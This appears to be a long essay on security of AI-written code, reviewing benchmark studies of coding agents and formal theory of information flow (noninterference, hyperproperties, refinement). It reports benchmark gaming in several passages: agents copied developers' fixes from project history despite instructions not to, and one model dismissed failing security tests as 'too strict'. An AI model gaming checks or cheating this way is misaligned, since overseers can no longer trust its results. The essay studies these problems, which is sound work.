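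The vinext project's *Agent Guidelines* now require coding agents to search the Next.js tests before writing any code. Agents must also look at the Next.js source before fixing a bug because, according to the guidelines, they had skipped this step and the project had repeatedly shipped fixes that didn't match Next.js. PentesterLab suggests another source of tests, the original program's past vulnerabilities. Developers can read how each attack worked and try it on the rewrite.

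Both remedies make the specification more complete by borrowing from Next.js, but Next.js also has flaws. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) lists twelve that came to light in May, including several ways to bypass middleware and several problems with caches. The latest version of vinext had none of them, partly because it lacked the features involved. In October, Hacktron's *Next.js Security Changelog* recorded a case in which Next.js itself left a value out of a cache key and could serve content meant for a different value, a mistake that a perfect copy would have reproduced.

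So vinext, a single project, can't show that AI writes less secure frameworks than people do. Studies of many models and tasks give a better idea of how often AI-written code is insecure.

### Four kinds of failure

Software can pass its tests and still be unacceptable for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Kind of failure | Example | What it takes to catch it |
|---|---|---|
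| Behaviour nobody tested | Vinext mixes up two overlapping requests | A test with the right input, timing or settings |
| Effects outside the observer's view | Version B of `upload` writes the key to a log | An observer who can also see the log |
| Properties no single run can show | `upload` returns a "random" receipt number that it has computed from the key | A comparison of several runs |
| Wishes nobody stated | Vinext gives one user's cached profile to everyone | Someone who knows the rule and writes it down |

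In the invented example of the receipt number, any one receipt looks random, so no single run of the program is evidently wrong. The problem appears only when a tester compares runs and notices that the number depends on the key. Vinext's session mix-up involves two users, but one run of a server can include many requests, and both of theirs belong to the same run. A tester who knows which session is Bob's can therefore see the error in that run alone.

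Most of vinext's flaws were therefore behaviour nobody tested. Returning Bob's session to Alice and showing the admin page without a login are malfunctions that any Next.js developer would have recognised. The cache flaw also went untested, but it arose because nobody had stated what they wanted. Some developers even wanted the behaviour that Hacktron reported as a vulnerability.

Hacktron's list contains almost no findings whose effects fall outside the observer's view. The closest is a medium-severity finding that vinext leaked certain headers, meant for a single connection, when it forwarded requests to outside servers. A tester who looked only at the page in the browser would probably not notice the leak.

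All three of vinext's main flaws affect the responses a visitor receives, and Hacktron demonstrated them by sending requests from outside. Vinext is therefore weaker evidence against behavioural specification than it first appears. A defender of the behavioural view can fairly say that Cloudflare tested too little behaviour, and that the remedy is to test more.

That answer is harder to give for the cache flaw, because the Next.js features and tests that Cloudflare copied did not include the missing rule. Cloudflare could have started by requiring that nothing obtained with one user's credentials appear in another user's response unless the developer has allowed it. This requirement rules out both the shared cache entry and the session mix-up. It still describes observable behaviour, so a tester can check it from outside, but whoever writes it has to ask what the software must keep secret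 as well as what it must do.

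## How often does AI-written code work but fail on security, and do stated requirements help?

Researchers measure how often working code is insecure by giving AI models hundreds of programming tasks and running two sets of tests on each finished program. One set checks that the program does its job, and the other attacks it, much as Hacktron attacked vinext. The researchers never show the models the attacks, and the task descriptions usually don't mention security.

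### One program, two sets of tests

BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well AI models write website backends, the part of a site that runs on the server. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) describes one of the tasks, a service where people register and log in. The functional test creates two users and checks that both can log in. Testers then run exploits, which are working attacks, against the same program. The program succeeds only if it passes the functional tests and every exploit fails. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) reports that in the first results, which covered 11 models, exploits worked against roughly half of the backends that passed the functional tests.

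SusVibes, another benchmark from 2025, is built from open-source Python projects whose developers had once repaired a security flaw. In each task, the affected feature is removed and a coding agent rewrites it from a description of what it should do. *Is AI Coding Safe* (Compagna, 2026) gives the first results. One of the strongest combinations, SWE-Agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, produced working code for 61% of 200 tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%. *Is Vibe Coding Safe* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same combination produced working and secure code for 11.8% of the 186 tasks in the final version.

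These percentages are shares of all tasks. A user who has accepted a working program needs a different number:

insecure share of working code = 1 − (working and secure ÷ working)

In the first SusVibes results, about 83% of the solutions that worked failed the security tests (1 − 10.5/61). Security tests mean little without functional tests, because a program that does nothing passes every security test.

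A benchmark with functional and security tests is fair only if it is possible to pass both. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, checked this for LSCBench, which has 450 tasks made from 150 real vulnerabilities. They ran the tests on the original, vulnerable code and on the repaired code. The functional tests had to pass on both versions, and the security tests had to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the repaired code. The functional tests therefore cannot distinguish the vulnerable code from the repaired code, just as the specification of `upload` cannot distinguish version A from version B.

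In one LSCBench task, an agent had to write a service that imports archives of files in YAML, a text format for data. Kimi-K3 wrote the service and 33 checks, and found and fixed a bug in how its code handled corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It had used the YAML library's default parser, which an attacker can abuse because an uploaded file determines what kinds of program objects the server creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe parser and passed every test.

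### The gap in 2026

Wu and colleagues tested six agents, and five of them produced working code for about 90% of the tasks. But the best on security, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1% of the tasks. The others scored between 16.4% and 24.7%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was tested and also helped write the tasks, but it ranked in the middle.

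The six models often succeeded on different tasks. At least one wrote secure, working code for 198 tasks, while all six did so for only 19. This gives some support for having one company's model review another's code. But no model succeeded on the other 252 tasks, more than half of the benchmark, so the worry that models share blind spots is also justified.

A July 2026 study found a similar gap. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report (a research organisation, not StrongDM's log of the same name) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 coding tasks from SusVibes and CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short snippets. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models solved 83–95% of tasks correctly, compared with 44–61% for an earlier generation. Only 24–36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that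 the task was designed to expose.

Checkmarx, which sells application-security tools, initiated and paid for the study. Its page on the study, *Capability Without Security*, says that The Weather Report kept full control of the design and conclusions. The page also words the result differently, as 24% to 36% of the working code. Because most of the code worked, the two readings differ by only a few percentage points.

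Compagna's employer, Endor Labs, also sells security tools. It runs a public leaderboard of commercial agents tested on SusVibes. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 (original study) | 61.0% | 10.5% | 83% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 72% |
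| Cursor, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7% | 13.4% | 82% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 91% |

The agent whose code worked most often wrote some of the least secure code. In one of Kabanov's tests, the model with the most correct code also came last for security. Compagna's headline claim, that about 83% of the agents' code contains vulnerabilities, seems to come from subtracting the best secure score from 100%. That would count code that doesn't work as vulnerable, so the last column is a better guide.

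Compagna also found that agents cheated. Each SusVibes project comes with its full history, including the developers' fix for the flaw, and agents copied that fix despite instructions not to look. SWE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 163 of 200 tasks. Endor Labs now excludes results it traces to copying. Wu and colleagues deleted the history from their tasks and cut off the agents' internet access.

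### Whether newer models are safer

Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has tested models since 2025. According to its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do, and the company's own scanner checks the result for known flaws. The 80 tasks cover four languages and four types of weakness. The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) reports that Veracode has tested more than 100 models in four rounds. On average, 56% of the code passed in the summer of 2026, compared with 55% in the first round.

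Pass rates vary widely around that average, by model and even more by type of weakness. In the summer edition of Veracode's *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 68%, while six of the 11 new models scored between 50% and 53%. Models built for coding did slightly worse than general ones. According to Veracode figures quoted in Dhuri's *Specification Before Generation* (2026), models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection but only 15% of those on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as a program in another visitor's browser.

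Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They ran attacks against 380,800 short programs from 32 models, covering three generations from each of seven developers. In every model family, the newest generation wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did. For OpenAI's leading models, the share of all programs that worked but were insecure fell by about 20 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, then stopped falling, and was 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced working code 94% of the time, but 28% of all its programs worked and were insecure.

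Both findings can be true because Veracode averages over many models, including weaker ones, so its figure can stay flat while the best models from some developers improve. But an upgrade can bring back old mistakes. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often made errors with very large integers, a problem that had almost disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Which flaws the models miss

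AI agents are better at some kinds of security than others. Wu and colleagues grouped their tasks by what a programmer has to do to prevent each security flaw. Agents did best on memory safety tasks, such as checking that a program doesn't read past the end of a list, where they wrote working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts. They managed this in 2.4% of attempts when a server had to refuse to fetch addresses chosen by an attacker, and in 0.7% when the code had to avoid revealing private information.

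Wu and colleagues point out that a careful programmer routinely checks the length of a list. But the code doesn't show which data a response may reveal, so the programmer has to know how people will use the program and who might attack it. The rule missing from vinext's cache also depended on this kind of knowledge.

*AI generated code found to produce predictable weaknesses* (Bushell-Embling, 2026) describes an evaluation of 1,760 complete codebases written by 16 models. The codebases had an average of 15 confirmed vulnerabilities each, and the most common type was sensitive information in log files, which is the flaw in version B of `upload`. The evaluation comes from Secure Code Warrior, which trains developers to write secure code and so benefits from such results.

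A software library can supply a requirement that the specification leaves out. Santos de Moura and colleagues studied programs that check signed tokens, which websites use to recognise logged-in users. A secure program accepts only tokens signed with the expected method. They found that 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the working Python programs. The Python library requires the programmer to specify a signing method before it will read a token, so nearly all the Python programs specified one.

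### Reminders, threat models and reviews

The simplest remedy is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues reran four of their models, adding one sentence to each task to ask for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Working and secure without the reminder | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
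| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The one-sentence reminder hardly changed the share of working code. For three of the models, the gain in programs that were both secure and working was large for such a small addition, although most tasks still ended without such a program. The reminder did little to prevent problems with private information or with addresses chosen by an attacker.

In Kabanov's tests, a similar instruction to follow security best practice helped much less, adding only 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks from real projects. Andročec describes mixed results from earlier work. A general reminder in BaxBench helped models that reason before answering but not the others, and in another study, of five models, the number of vulnerabilities did not fall significantly. These studies differ in wording, tasks and models, so it is hard to say why Wu and colleagues saw a bigger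 effect.

Kabanov also set the models to reason harder, which didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Having the models first write a threat model, a list of likely attacks and the defences against them, raised the share of working and secure answers to 43–49%. A separate security review after the coding brought it to 47–56%. The extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone, and about half the tasks still ended in insecure code.

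### Writing the requirements down

A reminder to write secure code leaves the model to decide what "secure" means for a particular program. Four experiments from 2026 gave the models explicit requirements, ranging from one paragraph covering all kinds of web application to a set of rules for a single application.

Andročec wrote specifications for 100 applications, ranging from a page that greets a visitor by name to systems with several kinds of user. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each built every application twice, once from the plain specification and once with a paragraph of security rules added. The rules included storing passwords only in scrambled form, letting users act only on their own data and keeping secrets out of the source code. Automated scanners reported about a third fewer problems per application when the agents had the rules, and the effect was the same for both tools.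 Nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit the reported problems.

With the rules, the agents used roughly twice as many outside software packages, often to add logins to applications that had no users. The applications built this way had a greater number of serious warnings about known flaws in their packages, although serious findings in the agents' own code fell by nearly half. Andročec blames the extra warnings on the agents' choice of packages, not on the rules. But the rules named mechanisms, such as secure session cookies, which encouraged agents to add them where nobody needed them. Parnas's advice to say what a module must do and leave the method open seems to apply to security as well.

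Dhuri's rules are narrower, with 267 words covering backend programs for finance and healthcare. One forbids ordinary floating-point numbers for money, because they can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. Another requires that a payment request received twice take effect only once. Five models did 50 Python tasks with and without the rules. Dhuri's automatic checks found 148 violations without the rules and 23 with them. Bandit, an independent security scanner, found 53 problems without the rules and 11 with them. The rules helped most with models that had more violations without them. Violations fell from 44 to 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 12 to 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

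Dhuri took the rules from his own book and wrote the checks to match them, but he fixed the analysis in advance and published every output. The experiment is better evidence that stating requirements helps in general than that it helps with security, because only 11 of the 125 violations that disappeared concerned logins and access. Most involved money, repeated requests or dates. Dhuri also didn't test whether the programs worked. He didn't compare the rules with an equally long text that contained none, so some of the improvement may have come from the models doing more reasoning in response to a longer prompt.

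Farinha did test whether the code worked. His tool reads each task and selects relevant requirements from a security manual. On 59 short Python tasks from the DualGauge benchmark, the share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0% with the tool. However, the number that passed both the security and the functional tests rose only from 12 to 18, which could be chance. On 28 BaxBench tasks, the share of working programs that no exploit could break rose from 65% to 86%. But the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21, so the number that were both working and secure only went from 17 to 18.

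Six BaxBench programs passed functional tests without the stated requirements but failed with them. Two had ordinary bugs, and the other four were stricter than the tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test registers a user with the password "pass1". Another would not start because the benchmark's secret key was only 11 characters long.

In such cases the security rule and the tests require different behaviour. An agent that has to revise its code until every test passes, like the one that wrote vinext, would have to weaken the password rule. Anyone who adds security requirements to a specification therefore needs to check that the existing tests don't conflict with them. Farinha wrote the manual and the tool, works for a software-security company and classified the failures alone, although other people created the benchmarks.

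The most specific requirements come from *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* by Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues (2026), who work for EPAM, a software company. They had GPT-5.3-Codex build a booking system for tennis courts under three conditions. The agent received either the functional specification alone, the specification plus a general security standard (the OWASP Application Security Verification Standard), or the specification plus a security model of the booking system itself. The general standard can require a program to check permissions, but only the system's own security model can include rules such as that a manager may change bookings only at the courts they manage, or that nobody may remove the last administrator.

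The researchers built the system three times under each condition and ran 221 hidden tests. The table gives the number of failures in the most typical run.

| What the tests cover | Tests | No security requirements | General standard | Model of the booking system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business rules | 43 | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Protection of administrator accounts | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Permissions | 30 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
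| Checks on input | 38 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Match with the published interface | 34 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| All 15 categories | 221 | 50 | 42 | 36 |

The totals varied by no more than two between repeated runs, so the differences are unlikely to be noise. The specific security model helped most with business rules, which a general standard can't include. It did no better than the standard on input checks, where general advice already covers much of what a programmer needs. The results come from a single application, the same researchers designed the security model and the benchmark, and the test suite covers ordinary functions as well as security. Some of the 36 remaining failures are harmless differences in the format of a reply.

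### Never told, or told and still wrong?

A model may write insecure code because nobody told it that a security property was required. The 2025 edition of Veracode's *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* points out that a developer can ask for a database query without saying how to build it safely, which leaves the choice to the model. A model may also know about the requirement and fail to meet it. Farinha calls the first case a specification failure and the second a capability failure, and notes that a low benchmark score can't distinguish them if the model never received the requirements.

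One BaxBench prompt names the exact weaknesses that the exploits will target, which a real developer could rarely do. This helps to separate failures caused by missing requirements from those the model produces even when it has them. When Farinha ran Claude Opus 4.5 without this prompt, exploits succeeded against 9 of the 23 programs that the testers could fully assess. With it, they succeeded against 4 of 21. The samples are small, but the results suggest that missing requirements caused about half of the failures and that the model got the rest wrong even when the prompt named the weaknesses.

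In one of the BaxBench tasks, an attacker can supply a search pattern that keeps the server busy for a very long time. The model didn't prevent this when given no security requirements. It also failed when given the 41 that Farinha's tool selected, because none of them mentioned the problem. When the prompt named the weakness, the model wrote the defence and its program passed. Similarly, in two of Dhuri's tasks whose descriptions emphasised time zones, no model made a mistake that his checks could detect, with or without his rules.

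Kabanov's results are the best evidence for the other explanation. The models could often name the right defence when asked, and in several cases one wrote that defence into its planning notes and then produced vulnerable code. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on secure code generation, proposes a way to measure this gap between knowing a security principle and acting on it. A longer specification is unlikely to be enough to prevent such failures, so someone has to check the code.

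The tasks that failed despite Wu and colleagues' reminder are harder to interpret. An instruction to be secure doesn't specify which data are private, so some of those failures also come from missing requirements. Wu and colleagues' security experts also read the records of 120 failed attempts. Kimi-K3 tended to treat the specification as complete and leave out any defence the specification didn't mention. When its own tests exposed a security problem, it sometimes concluded that "the test is too strict". An explicit requirement would have left less room for that conclusion. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability, so if a security requirement isn't written down, a model may instead follow an insecure example it has already learned.

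Missing requirements therefore seem to explain a large part of the gap, though the share depends on the model and the type of flaw. The experiments that supplied detailed requirements are still too small to estimate that share reliably.

### Flaws that attacks from outside miss

Wu and colleagues required every security test in LSCBench to attack the running program from outside and observe what it did, and BaxBench's exploits also attack a running program. Both benchmarks therefore measure behaviour, and a fuller description of that behaviour would have ruled out the vulnerable programs, as it would have ruled out most of vinext's flaws. The high failure rates are strong evidence that ordinary specifications omit important behaviour, but much weaker evidence that behaviour is the wrong thing to specify.

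An attack of this kind would reveal no flaw in version B of `upload` unless the tester could also read the log. Tools that examine source code can find some flaws that never show up in a program's responses, but only if someone has specified what to look for. One of Dhuri's rules forbids programs to log credentials, which excludes version B. None of his nine checks tests for this, so his results don't show whether the models' code complied.

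Farinha searched the code of his BaxBench programs for protections that no test checked. He found precautions about what gets logged in 16 of the 28 programs written with his requirements, in 7 of those written with the prompt that names the tested weaknesses, and in only 1 of those written with neither. This suggests that stated requirements affect parts of a program that the benchmark doesn't score, though a text search can't show that the precautions work.

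## Is keeping a secret a property of behaviour?

A tester who can read the logs can check Dhuri's rule against logging credentials one run at a time. If a credential appears in the log, that run broke the rule, whatever the program does in other runs. But a tester can't tell from a single run that `upload` computed a receipt number from the key, so a specification that forbids this needs a requirement that compares runs.

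### Requirements on a single run

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use the term "trace property" for a requirement that each run meets or breaks on its own. A trace property P is a set of acceptable traces. A program whose traces form the set T satisfies P if all of them are acceptable:

T ⊆ P

The definition of refinement uses the same set inclusion, so a specification that says which traces are acceptable is itself a trace property.

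Some trace properties are about security. Clarkson and Schneider's examples include the rules that a program may not write to the network after reading a file and that every operation must be within the rights of the user who requested it. Vinext broke a rule like the second when it served an admin page to a visitor who hadn't logged in. Both are safety properties, because an observer could detect a violation in a finite time and nothing later in the run could undo it. A liveness property, such as the requirement that every request eventually gets a reply, can still be met whatever has happened so far in the run. Every trace property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

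The rule about network writes protects the file by closing that route completely. This also blocks harmless messages, so the rule is no use for a program that must read files and answer requests. Such a program needs a rule that lets it send messages but keeps the secret out of them.

### Comparing two runs

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a rule of this kind and named it noninterference. In a system with administrators and visitors, the administrators do not interfere with the visitors if nothing the administrators do affects what any visitor sees. This means that deleting the administrators' commands from any sequence of commands and running the rest must give every visitor the same output as running the full sequence.

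This is a strict standard. In one example, the commands for creating, changing and deleting a certain file must not interfere with a particular user. If the file didn't exist at the start, the system must always report to that user that it doesn't exist, even after someone else has created it.

For a program with public and secret inputs, noninterference means that any two runs with equal public inputs have equal public outputs. For every pair of runs r₁ and r₂:

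public_in(r₁) = public_in(r₂) ⟹ public_out(r₁) = public_out(r₂)

The rule doesn't stop a program from using the secret. *The thousand-and-one cryptographers* (McIver and Morgan, 2009) compares two one-line programs that set a visible variable v from a hidden variable h. The program v := 0 × h is secure because v is always 0, but v := 1 × h copies the secret into v.

A single run can't show that a program leaks a secret. Suppose a program receives the public number 3 and the secret number 4, and returns 7. It may have added the secret to the public number, or it may add 4 to everything. If a second run with the public number 3 and the secret 5 returns 8, the output must depend on the secret. If it returns 7 again, this pair of runs shows no leak, although another pair might.

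Longer lists of acceptable results don't solve the problem, even if each entry records the secret as well as the output. Here are three programs with a one-bit key and no public input:

| Program | Output when the key is 0 | Output when the key is 1 | Keeps the key secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Always returns 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Returns the key | 0 | 1 | No |

A list that accepts both secure programs has to include all four combinations of key and output. But then it also accepts the program that returns the key, because both of that program's results are on the list.

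### Properties of a whole set of runs

Clarkson and Schneider's solution is to judge all of a program's traces together. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces. Each set in H describes one acceptable program, so a program satisfies H if its complete set of traces is one of them:

T ∈ H

For the one-bit programs, H would contain the set of traces for the program that always returns 0 and the set for the program that always returns 1. It would leave out the set for the program that returns the key, although each trace in that set also appears in one of the sets in H.

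Some hyperproperties don't involve secrets. For example, "the average response time over all runs is under a second" is a hyperproperty because a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast, whereas "the average response time in each run is under a second" is a trace property.

Some violations take more than two runs to find. Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and must never output all k across its runs. If each run outputs one share, an observer needs k runs to show that the system has broken the rule. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement "k-safety" if k partial runs are always enough to prove a violation, so the two-run form of noninterference is 2-safety.

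Every information-flow policy that Clarkson and Schneider examined was a hyperproperty and not a trace property. They don't claim this holds for all such policies, because researchers haven't agreed on a definition of an information-flow policy.

### A request identifier that is the key

Suppose a service gives each request an identifier, which the caller can quote later when asking about it. The specification says that the service may return any 128-bit identifier. The service also holds a 128-bit secret key, and an agent writes this:

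```
def request_id(key):
    return key
```

The specification allows all 2^128 possible values, and the key is one of them, so the program can be proved to refine the specification. But everyone who receives an identifier also receives the whole key.

Requiring a different identifier for every request wouldn't keep the key secret. A program could meet that requirement by returning the key plus the request's number, going back to zero after the largest 128-bit value. The identifiers wouldn't repeat until the service had handled 2^128 requests, but anyone who knew the method could subtract the request's number to recover the key.

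Less conspicuous choices can also carry a secret. Suppose a search function may return its matches in any order. Thirty-five different matches have about 10^40 possible orders, more than the number of 128-bit keys. A program could therefore encode a whole key in the order of the results while still returning the right matches.

Refining a system can make it leak a secret, which researchers call the refinement paradox. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate it with a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is. Refinement allows a programmer to remove possibilities, so the programmer may remove the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 and always output h. This reveals the secret, because the system relied on the removed outputs to hide it. Removing possibilities can't violate a trace property, because if every run in a set is acceptable, so is every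 run in a smaller set.

The word "any" in the specification is also ambiguous. It may let the programmer choose how to produce identifiers, or require the program to choose each one at run time in a way that reveals nothing. Ordinary refinement treats both kinds of choice alike. In an earlier text, McIver and Morgan remark that the paradox isn't really one, since ordinary refinement doesn't preserve a program's speed either.

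### When refinement is safe

Clarkson and Schneider show that the hyperproperties that survive refinement are the subset-closed ones. A hyperproperty is subset-closed if, whenever a set of traces satisfies it, every subset does too. The two-run form of noninterference is subset-closed, because removing runs can't create a new pair that breaks the rule.

A specification that includes this rule would therefore exclude the program that returns its key. Unfortunately, it would also exclude an honest service that picks its identifiers at random, because two identical requests would get different identifiers. To admit the honest service, a specification could use a weaker rule, that the set of possible outputs is the same for every key. For any public input x and any keys k₁ and k₂:

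outputs(x, k₁) = outputs(x, k₂)

But this weaker rule is not subset-closed, so refinement can break it. It also doesn't depend on how likely each output is. If Clarkson and Schneider's system picks 0, 1 or h with equal probability, its output matches the secret two-thirds of the time but still satisfies the rule. A good specification for random identifiers would require every identifier to be equally likely whatever the key is. Hyperproperties can express this too, once the traces record probabilities.

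Another solution is to specify the output completely. The specification of `upload` says that the function returns the file's checksum. Each file has only one correct checksum, so a correct return value can't reveal anything about the key. More generally, if a specification fixes every public output for each public input, any program that meets it satisfies noninterference for those outputs.

This makes Parnas's advice to leave decisions to the implementer riskier than it looks, because a choice that affects the output can reveal a secret. The specification can still leave such a choice open if it requires that the result not depend on the secret. Choices that affect only the program's internals do no harm here.

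### Preserving the observer's ignorance

*The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) repairs the definition of refinement. A program must still do only what the specification allows, but it must also reveal no more than the specification does.

Morgan imagines an attacker who knows the source code and can see a visible variable v but not a hidden variable h. To track what the attacker can work out, Morgan adds a set H, called the shadow, to the program's state. H contains every value that h could still have as far as the attacker can tell. If the program reveals whether h is odd or even, for example, H loses half its values.

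Every result (v₂, h₂, H₂) of the program must then correspond to some result (v₁, h₁, H₁) of the specification such that:

v₁ = v₂, h₁ = h₂ and H₁ ⊆ H₂

The variables must have the same values, and the attacker must be unable to rule out any value of h that the specification leaves open.

In the identifier example, suppose the attacker starts out knowing nothing about the key. If the service picks an identifier without using the key, H still contains all 2^128 keys. After the program returns the key, H contains only one. The first set is not a subset of the second, so the program does not refine the specification in Morgan's sense.

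In McIver and Morgan's smallest example, the specification lets v and h each end up as 0 or 1, in any combination. Both programs below refine it in the ordinary sense.

| | Possible final values of (v, h) | What v reveals about h |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Nothing |
| Program that always sets v to 0 | (0,0), (0,1) | Nothing |
| Program that makes v and h equal | (0,0), (1,1) | Its exact value |

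Only the program that always sets v to 0 passes the stricter test. It rules out some visible outcomes, but an attacker who sees v = 0 still can't tell whether h is 0 or 1.

Morgan has to assume a powerful attacker, and counts the key as revealed as soon as a program copies it into a visible variable, even if the program then overwrites it with zero. The assumption is needed because programmers must be able to improve one piece of code without rereading the rest. Suppose the instruction after the overwrite sets the same variable to any value. Setting it to zero first is then pointless, so a programmer may delete that step. Another programmer may delete the next instruction as well, because "any value" includes the value already there. The key is now left in the visible variable, although neither change involved a secret.

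A useful rule has to accept real programs, since a rule that rejected every program would also preserve ignorance. McIver and Morgan test their rule on a small protocol. Two cryptographers are choosing dessert, and only a cream cake and a biscuit are left. They flip a coin that nobody else can see. Each writes down their real choice if it lands heads and the opposite choice if it lands tails, then gives the note to the waiter. The waiter can tell them whether they want different desserts without learning who wants the cake.

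The specification is a single line that requires revealing whether the two choices agree. McIver and Morgan prove that the notes reveal exactly that to an outsider, and extend the method to a well-known protocol for any number of diners.

Morgan's solution covers programs that run one step after another. *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) generalises it to models of whole organisations, including their people and policies.

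### How to check for a leak

The simplest check is to run the program twice with the same public inputs and different secrets, then compare what the observer sees. If the program uses random numbers, the tester also supplies the same ones both times. An identifier service that ignores its key will then return the same identifier twice, while the program that returns its key will give two different results.

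This test can raise false alarms. McIver and Morgan prove that a program can publish the exclusive-or of a secret bit and a random bit without revealing anything about the secret, as long as the random bit stays hidden. But if the tester holds the random bit fixed, the published result changes with the secret, and the test reports a leak. A test of a few pairs can also miss a real leak that appears only with other keys.

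A proof can cover every pair. Standard automatic checkers examine one run at a time, as *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) explains, so researchers turn the two runs into one. They place a program P next to a copy P′ in which every variable has a new name, so that neither copy can affect the other. This method, self-composition, turns the question about pairs into an ordinary precondition and postcondition:

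{public inputs of P = public inputs of P′} P; P′ {public outputs of P = public outputs of P′}

For an identifier service, the doubled program would look like this:

```
id1 = make_id(request, key1, random_bits)
id2 = make_id(request, key2, random_bits)
assert id1 == id2
```

Proving the assertion for all requests, keys and random bits shows that the identifiers don't depend on the key. Clarkson and Schneider generalise the method by proving that k copies are enough to check any k-safety requirement.

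Self-composition can be difficult in practice. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) quotes Terauchi and Aiken, who found that the automatic tools they tried couldn't check many realistic programs efficiently, or at all. They attributed this to the symmetry and redundancy of a program that contains everything twice. Writing the proofs by hand and having a computer check the steps takes considerable work and expertise.

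Information-flow types are usually cheaper. The programmer labels each variable as public or secret, and a tool checks every line of code against fixed rules. It accepts a line that adds a public number to a secret variable, but rejects one that copies a secret into a public variable. It also has to reject indirect copying:

```
public = 0
if secret == 1:
    public = 1
```

If the secret is a single bit, the public variable ends up equal to it, even though no line copies the secret into it. The rules therefore forbid changing public variables inside a branch that depends on a secret. According to Portland State University's *Information-flow Security*, a program that passes all these checks satisfies noninterference.

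The rules also reject some secure programs. If h is secret, a simple checker labels 0 × h secret too, although the result is always 0. *A Monadic Framework for Relational Verification* (2017) uses types where they work and a proof for secure code that the types would reject.

A type checker analyses a program's code, but it establishes something about the program's behaviour. It can do this for code no person has read, provided someone has labelled the secrets correctly.

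### When a program has to reveal something

Strict noninterference rules out some necessary programs, including a password check. If two users type the same guess and only one has that password, the check must give them different answers. The public output therefore depends on a secret. As Sabelfeld and Sands explain in *Declassification*, even a failed attempt reveals to an attacker that the guess was wrong.

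An attacker guessing a four-digit PIN starts with 10,000 possibilities. A wrong guess leaves 9,999, and a correct guess reveals the PIN. A specification has to allow each guess to release this much information and no more. Deliberately releasing part of a secret is called declassification.

One way to specify it, delimited release, is to name the expression whose value the program may reveal. For a PIN check, the expression is `guess == pin`. The rule then compares only runs in which this expression has the same value:

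equal public inputs and equal values of (guess == pin) ⟹ equal public outputs

Suppose an attacker guesses 0000. The guess is wrong whether the PIN is 1234 or 5678, so the program must respond the same way in both cases. A program that also returned the PIN's first digit would break the rule, because it would return 1 for the first PIN and 5 for the second.

The rule doesn't limit the number of guesses. An attacker can find any four-digit PIN in at most 10,000 attempts, which a computer can make quickly. A specification should therefore also limit attempts. This limit is a trace property because a single record of the guesses shows whether the program enforced it.

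Sabelfeld and Sands sort declassification policies by what the program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. A policy that covers only one of these may leave a gap. Suppose a policy lets a shop record up to four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase but doesn't specify who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them could pick four new digits each time and collect all 16 after four purchases.

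Naming the wrong expression can also release much more than intended. Websites usually store a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is hard to turn back into the original. A policy might let a program reveal this hash. If no other password has the same hash, any two runs with equal hashes must also have equal passwords. Delimited release then has no differing passwords to compare, so it accepts a program that prints the password itself, however hard the hash is to reverse.

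McIver and Morgan's approach needs no separate rule for declassification. The specification reveals everything the program is allowed to reveal, and a program that refines it in the stricter sense cannot reveal more. For a PIN check, the specification would reveal whether the guess was right. Whoever writes the specification still has to decide whether that disclosure is acceptable.

### Secrecy as a requirement on behaviour

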